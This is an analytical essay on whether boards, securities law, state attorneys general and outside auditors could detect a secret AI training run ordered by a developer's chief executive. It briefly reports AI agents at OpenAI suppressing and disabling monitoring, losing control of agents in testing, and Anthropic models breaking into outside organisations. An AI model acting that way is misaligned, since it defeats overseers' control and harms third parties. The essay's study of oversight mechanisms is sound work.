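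On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claim. He held that the term "cannot reasonably be interpreted to cover a company's cybersecurity controls", such as its password rules, as quoted in Mondaq's *Partial Motion to Dismiss Granted in SolarWinds*. He read the provision as covering controls that keep the financial information used in a company's reports accurate and complete. He warned that the SEC's reading would let the agency regulate even the padlocks on storage sheds.

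The SEC had applied its broader theory only weeks earlier. R.R. Donnelley, a printing company, settled charges that its poor response to a ransomware attack was a failure of accounting controls. Two SEC commissioners dissented (Morrison, 2024, *Cyber*). Because of the settlement, no judge ruled on the theory in that case.

No court appears to have applied the SolarWinds ruling to compute logs. If other judges follow it, the law on internal accounting controls will probably cover these logs only if they affect a number in the accounts.

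| Compute record | Effect on the accounts | Probably an accounting control? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices and the register of chips the company owns | They determine expenses and assets | Yes |
| The split of GPU-hours between research and serving customers | It determines how much the company reports under each heading | Yes |
| The label that distinguishes one research job from another | Usually none | No |
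| Logins and permissions to start jobs | None directly | No |

The SEC would have a better argument about computing time than it had about passwords, because each GPU-hour has a price and someone who takes 720,000 of them has used up something the company paid for. But Engelmayer read the phrase about access to assets as part of a rule on accounting, so the SEC would still have to connect the missing hours to the company's financial reports. His decision does not bind other courts.

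Even the SEC's broader reading would not do much about a dishonest chief executive. The statute's test is whether management authorised the use of an asset, and the chief executive is part of management. He could approve a secret training run without the directors' knowledge and still satisfy the wording of the rule.

Section 13(b)(2)(A), a neighbouring provision, may be more useful. It requires books and records that reflect transactions and uses of assets accurately and "in reasonable detail", and another SEC rule forbids anyone to falsify them. Neither sets a minimum amount. An investigator could argue that a scheduler entry used to charge a job to a budget is such a record. But a court could follow Engelmayer's approach and decide that the entry is a technical log with no bearing on the accounts.

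Engelmayer also rejected a claim about how information reached senior managers. Listed companies need "disclosure controls", which are procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to publish. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds staff had not passed on serious security problems in time. But SolarWinds had a system for rating and escalating incidents, and the judge did not accept that mistakes in applying it proved it was inadequate. A developer could make the same defence if an analyst wrongly closed an alert about a supposedly idle chip.

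The claims that survived concerned what SolarWinds had told the public about its security. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* advises companies to weigh the benefits of publishing detailed statements about their controls against the risk that the SEC will use those statements in court. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, before they reached trial, but they still suggest that a developer is most exposed through its public statements. If it tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and an executive has kept one out of the tests, the statement may be misleading even if the accounts include every GPU-hour.

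Warnings about risk can also mislead. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that its models may take harmful actions on their own, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Such a warning protects a company less if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet because the company had described data-security problems as only possible after finding one in its Google+ social network.

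### The materiality gap

Financial audits concentrate on material errors, and a dangerous training run can cost far too little to be material. As a developer spends more, the materiality threshold rises further above the cost of such a run.

Anthropic's listing showed how much it spends on computing power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, which implies operating costs of about $12.7 billion. Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that $7.3 billion went on computing capacity. Compute was therefore about 58 percent of operating costs, somewhat less than the 70 percent that Epoch AI's earlier estimates implied. Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

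Future bills are much larger. Anthropic is contractually obliged to pay about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing capacity and the facilities behind it, The Tech Portal reports. One supplier, SpaceX, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the agreed capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, roughly $1,200 a second, the $2,100 fine-tuning run from the earlier examples would cost as much as two seconds of the contract, and the thirty-day run on a thousand chips as much as about half an hour.

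Auditors choose a threshold for each company, often starting from a percentage of revenue or profit. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so a threshold of 0.5 percent would be $166 million, enough for 77 of the thirty-day runs. A threshold based on profit would be stricter. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, and 5 percent of that is $28 million, enough for 13 such runs. At Alphabet, whose revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, 0.5 percent of revenue would be about $2 billion.

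Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because many kinds of misuse do not change the total. According to the Journal, as quoted by Zvi, Anthropic has cloud commitments of $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Under contracts like these, a secret run on chips that would otherwise be idle adds nothing to the bill.

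| What happens | Total compute expense | What changes in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A team logs a training run as an evaluation | Unchanged | Nothing, since both normally count as research |
| A team logs a training run as work for customers | Unchanged | Research looks cheaper and serving customers looks more expensive |
| A manager moves chips from safety research to a private project under the same label | Unchanged | Nothing |
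| An executive's other company uses reserved chips for free | Unchanged | A transaction with an insider is missing |

The second case could matter to investors if the sums were large. They watch the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, because it indicates whether a developer can make money from its models. Recording $500 million of training costs as costs of serving customers would lower the reported gross margin without changing the operating loss. An executive who wanted to impress investors would do the opposite and record the costs of serving customers as research.

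The SEC's staff told companies in 1999 that even a small error can be material if, for example, it hides an unlawful transaction or increases managers' pay. They also warned against leaving small deliberate errors uncorrected. This guidance, together with the duty to tell the audit committee about fraud of any size, gives a board good legal grounds to investigate a $2,100 computing run once somebody has found it. The guidance does little to help anyone find the run, because auditors plan most of their tests around dollar amounts.

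Published accounts also reveal little about a particular laboratory. SpaceX combines xAI's results with those of its rockets and satellites, and Alphabet's group reports do not include separate accounts for Google DeepMind. Companies leave out other information that would help outsiders judge the AI business. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SpaceX's June filing did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March.

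### Who controls each developer

At each of the four developers, a founder, a small group or a special body has unusual power over the board. Whether a developer is listed does not determine who chooses its directors.

| Developer | Listed company? | Legal home | Who elects most directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven |
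| xAI, part of SpaceX | Yes, since June 2026 | Texas | Elon Musk |
| OpenAI | No | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints them all |
| Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | Yes, since 2004 | Delaware | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom the two founders hold just over half the votes |

Two groups control **Anthropic**, and ordinary investors cannot outvote either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

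If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the founders' share without payment.

The trust gives Anthropic directors who do not owe their seats to the chief executive, which would help in choosing an investigating committee. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects. Zvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks its trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. Outsiders cannot fully check how secure the trust is because its governing agreement was not public in October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

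According to the same post, just before the listing one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tied vote. With six directors, the chief executive could therefore have blocked an investigation that three of them wanted. Anthropic planned to amend its charter again for the listing, so the tie-break may have changed.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both joined the board through the trust. This committee may be better placed than an audit committee to investigate a cheap but dangerous run, since it has no reason to apply a financial threshold. The board should decide in advance which committee receives reports of unexplained computing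 use, or each might assume the other is dealing with them.

Elon Musk controls **SpaceX**. According to its June filing, he would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the listing. He owns most of a special class of shares that elects a majority of the board, and his overall share of the votes lets him choose the remaining directors. He is also chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. xAI became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026, so an inquiry into a hidden computing run at xAI would normally fall to SpaceX's nine directors.

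SpaceX's board nevertheless formed a special committee in October 2026 to evaluate a possible merger with Tesla, and Tesla's board formed its own, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk had publicly called the merger a good idea. An inquiry into his own conduct would be a much harder test of the committees' independence.

OpenAI has operated through a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation since it restructured in October 2025. The foundation held about 26 percent of the shares at that time, but it can appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. It also has a safety and security committee that oversees the company's models, and it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The foundation could formally remove a company board that refused to investigate, but nearly the same people sat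 on both boards at the time of the restructuring, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Directors who ignored a warning at the company would be unlikely to discipline themselves at the foundation.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. For an inquiry, this status matters less than OpenAI's foundation, because the status alone does not let anyone replace a director. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls the status a bigger deal at Anthropic than the foundation is at OpenAI, which may be true for investors.

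**Google DeepMind** is one business within Alphabet, a much larger group. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares with ten votes each, although neither is chief executive. Alphabet's audit committee has authority over the whole group, so it can investigate DeepMind without the consent of DeepMind's managers. This could make an inquiry easier than at a company where the suspects also run the board. But Alphabet's directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud provider, which would leave them less time to look into a suspicious training run.

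### What a controlled company can skip

Anthropic and SpaceX are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees. It still needs an independent audit committee. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026), in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain Board Control*, found the same limit on these exemptions in SpaceX's filing.

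Anthropic has used one exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. That committee normally recommends who joins the board and its other committees. An executive could therefore influence who later investigates her colleagues, although the trust still elects most of the directors. Companies don't have to use the exemptions. Meta qualifies as a controlled company but has kept a mostly independent board.

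The surviving requirement, an audit committee, is valuable because the committee has its own budget and can hire outside lawyers and engineers even if the rest of the board is loyal to the founder. But Rule 10A-3 gives the committee authority over accounting and auditing, so if a founder argued that a $2,100 run was a research matter, the committee might have trouble showing that its mandate covered it. A board can prevent this argument by adding the accuracy of compute records to the committee's written charter.

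### Differences between Delaware and Texas

Federal law applies to listed companies in every state, but state law governs directors' duties and most shareholder suits against them. Where a company incorporates therefore affects the legal risk its directors face if they ignore a warning.

Under the *Zapata* test, a Delaware judge can refuse to end a suit even if the special litigation committee was independent. Texas law defers more to boards, requiring a court to dismiss a derivative suit if independent directors decide, in good faith and after a reasonable inquiry, that the suit is not in the company's interest. A listed company can also ask a Texas court to rule in advance on whether the members of certain committees are independent. An early ruling could help a committee avoid what happened to Coinbase's, which lost its motion after ten months of work. But a court that rules early may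 not know about ties that shareholders would later uncover.

Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of its shares, that shareholders must own before they bring a derivative suit. At SpaceX's initial valuation of about $1.77 trillion, a 3 percent stake would be worth about $53 billion, which few investors other than Musk could hope to own.

SpaceX's bylaws also restrict other suits. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* (2026), shareholders must generally bring their claims in the Texas Business Court. Claims outside that court's jurisdiction, including most claims about false statements to the market, would go to private arbitration. In both places shareholders must bring their claims individually, so an investor who lost $10,000 because of a hidden scandal would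 rarely find it worth paying a lawyer. The bylaws do not stop the SEC from suing. It is unclear whether courts will enforce the ban on joint claims in litigation, where it has less legal support than in arbitration.

Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, a listing can also make it easier for shareholders to sue a board for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. Shareholders of a private company must together own at least 2 percent of its shares, which would be $20 billion worth at a developer valued at $1 trillion. Shareholders of a listed company need either 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. A pension fund with that many shares could therefore sue if it suspected Anthropic's directors of ignoring a dangerous hidden model, while most of OpenAI's investors could not bring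 such a claim.

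## What happens when the chief executive or the founders are the suspects?

A board can suspend an engineer under investigation and lock her out of the company's systems the same day. A chief executive is harder to investigate because the people who keep the records, give evidence and advise the board may all depend on him. If he is also a founder with enough votes, he may be able to replace the directors.

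### How a senior suspect can block an inquiry

A chief executive could order an administrator to delete scheduler logs or close the investigators' accounts. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against "even the most senior insiders". It suggests dividing model development between teams, having several people review the code, and hashing a model's weights straight after training. If the company stored the hash in several safe places, a mismatch would reveal later changes to the model, but not tampering during training. A board could protect compute records in a similar way, for example by requiring two people, one of whom reports to the audit committee, to approve deleting any log.

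Forethought says a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but expects this to become harder as a company adopts more of them and keeps them from slowing down its staff. Fine-tuning remains a gap, because researchers do it all the time and any fine-tuning job could remove a model's safeguards. AI agents could also make a two-person rule less effective, because an executive who controlled them might not need an administrator's help. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

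Witnesses may fear for their jobs, so a board can forbid managers to dismiss them or cut their pay without the committee's consent, both during the inquiry and for a year or two afterward. But it is hard to prove why someone missed a promotion, and a company sometimes has a legitimate reason to discipline a witness. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Whoever is right, such a dismissal can silence other witnesses before a court decides whether it was lawful.

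A suspect may also steer the board towards advisers who already work for the company. A committee can avoid this by hiring its own advisers, but few firms have the necessary skills. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A committee that applied this rule would have fewer firms to choose from, and some of those might be too small for a long investigation.

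Directors also cannot act on warnings that never reach them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examines how warnings were supposed to reach OpenAI's board. One team looked for dangerous abilities in new models and reported to a safety advisory group, which decided whether to take a case to executives and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. The directors therefore relied for information on people chosen by the chief executive they were overseeing.

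Caputo proposes that the board ratify these appointments, protect the staff from removal, and pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. He compares this to the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms that a president cannot easily cut short. He acknowledges that protected safety teams could slow the company's decisions. They would also assess only the models they knew about, so they might never review a hidden training run.

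Delaware companies can stagger their directors' terms to make it harder for a controlling founder to replace them, because shareholders can then normally remove a director only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The founder could still wait for the terms to expire or, if the charter and bylaws allow it, add seats and fill them with allies. Directors can also lose their seats without a shareholder vote. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of those directors lost their seats when he returned.

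### What shareholders and states can compel

If the board does not act, shareholders have a narrow right to inspect records, but it is unlikely to cover scheduler logs. They have a better chance of seeing the logs through a derivative suit. If the suit survives the company's motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, question executives under oath and subpoena suppliers, which a special committee cannot do.

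To get that far in Delaware, shareholders who have not first asked the board to sue must usually allege specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors could not judge the claim impartially. They will not have seen the logs, so they will probably need a whistleblower or a press report. A judge dismissed the suit over Tesla and xAI after 22 months because the shareholders had sued in the wrong state. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it could easily have deleted old compute records before then.

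State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, and OpenAI's structure gives two of them extra influence. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that in September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review" because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California. They allowed the restructuring in October after OpenAI made a series of commitments. California's agreement is binding and requires an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO.

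That committee can hold back a model's release. Its chair sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but not on the company's, so the foundation has at least one director who is not also responsible for running the company. However, the commitments do not appear to give either attorney general routine access to compute records.

Investigators can obtain those records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered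 the public* (2026) reports that he blames the attack on the company's decisions and calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to only $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more.

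California could plausibly demand the compute logs of any test mentioned in its complaint. A demand for the logs of an unrelated training run would be harder to justify, and California would first have to suspect that the run existed. California says in the complaint that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency. The attorneys general would have less influence over Anthropic and SpaceX because neither has a charitable parent, although consumer protection laws still apply to both.

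Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. These audits will help find a hidden run only if the auditors can examine raw compute records. For example, if an auditor checked whether a developer had tested all its models but relied on the developer's own list of them, the audit would miss any hidden model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The text, much of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, sets out four layers of control:

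1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

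The fourth layer could help directors investigate a chief executive by giving them a source of information outside management. But the company still chooses the auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The four layers also cover how models behave, not who uses the chips.

No regulator can enforce the accord directly, but a company that falsely claimed to follow it might be accused of misleading the public, much as California has accused OpenAI.

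### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has since given METR more access than OpenAI has publicly agreed to give any evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

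METR still cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. If an executive were under investigation, METR therefore could not read the privileged findings of a special committee's lawyers.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It says they will have access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms vary:

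| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
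| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

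None of these projects appears designed to find unauthorised use of compute. METR could study OpenAI's largest run thoroughly without learning about any other run.

Lack of time also limits outside investigations. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

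### What it would take to rule out deception

Most outside assessments assume that the company is honest. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, for example, relied on drafts and further evidence that Anthropic supplied (METR, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and sets out what auditors would need at each level to reduce this reliance.

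| Level | Compute evidence | Hidden runs it could detect | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | The company's written statements about training | None | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Records of how the company allocates compute, and samples of training logs | None | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Detailed compute accounting with cryptographic proof of its origin, and continuous monitoring | Large runs | Possibly early 2027 |
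| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Even relatively small runs | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors would see some compute records but would assume that the company was not actively deceiving them, which is unsafe if the chief executive is the suspect.

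The third level would expose most attempts at concealment. Auditors might be able to confirm that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size, but a $2,100 fine-tuning run would probably fall below it. They would also have to trust that the monitoring equipment worked as intended. At this level, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

Only the fourth level could rule out serious deception by a well-funded company with a strong motive to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect the data centres without notice, and some would test the monitoring system by trying to defeat it. Governments would probably have to take part. An entirely new method of evasion might still succeed.

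Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million audit would cost about as much as 70 minutes of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The technology is not ready, and the table's dates for these levels assume large investments that begin soon. Companies would also have to reveal far more of their secrets.

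Rewarding whistleblowers who disclose unaccounted compute is one of the system's simpler measures, and boards can adopt it before the rest is in place. An engineer who found unexplained checkpoints would then have a financial reason to report them, although the reward would have to outweigh the risk to her career.

### Independent directors or outside verification?

Supporters of self-regulation generally want some outside scrutiny too, and even the White House accord includes an external auditor. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord's controls and audits should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. Supporters and critics of self-regulation disagree mainly over who should have the final say. Under the accord, the company chooses its auditor, and its own directors decide whether it has fixed the problems.

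It makes sense to give directors this responsibility because they can dismiss an executive, stop a training run and read material that the company would never show to an outsider. A private evaluator who discovers a hidden model can normally only report it. Outside testing is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

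In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that companies have too much control over which failures the public learns about. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create licensed organisations to check whether developers' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman has an interest in the debate because he runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach.

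They write that no independent institution would have discovered the recent hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies had kept quiet. This overstates the case for OpenAI, since Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack itself. The argument is more convincing for Anthropic, which learned that its models had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed old records months later. A hidden training run would be even easier to miss because it might have no outside victim.

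Caputo takes a middle position, since he thinks outside regulation would be necessary even if companies adopted his proposals. The directors' ability to deal with misuse of compute depends largely on whether they have a source of information that the chief executive does not control. An outside verifier with regular access to raw compute records could be that source, and the directors could then use their power to stop a run or suspend an executive. But if the suspect can replace the directors, the verifier also needs the right to take its findings to a regulator.
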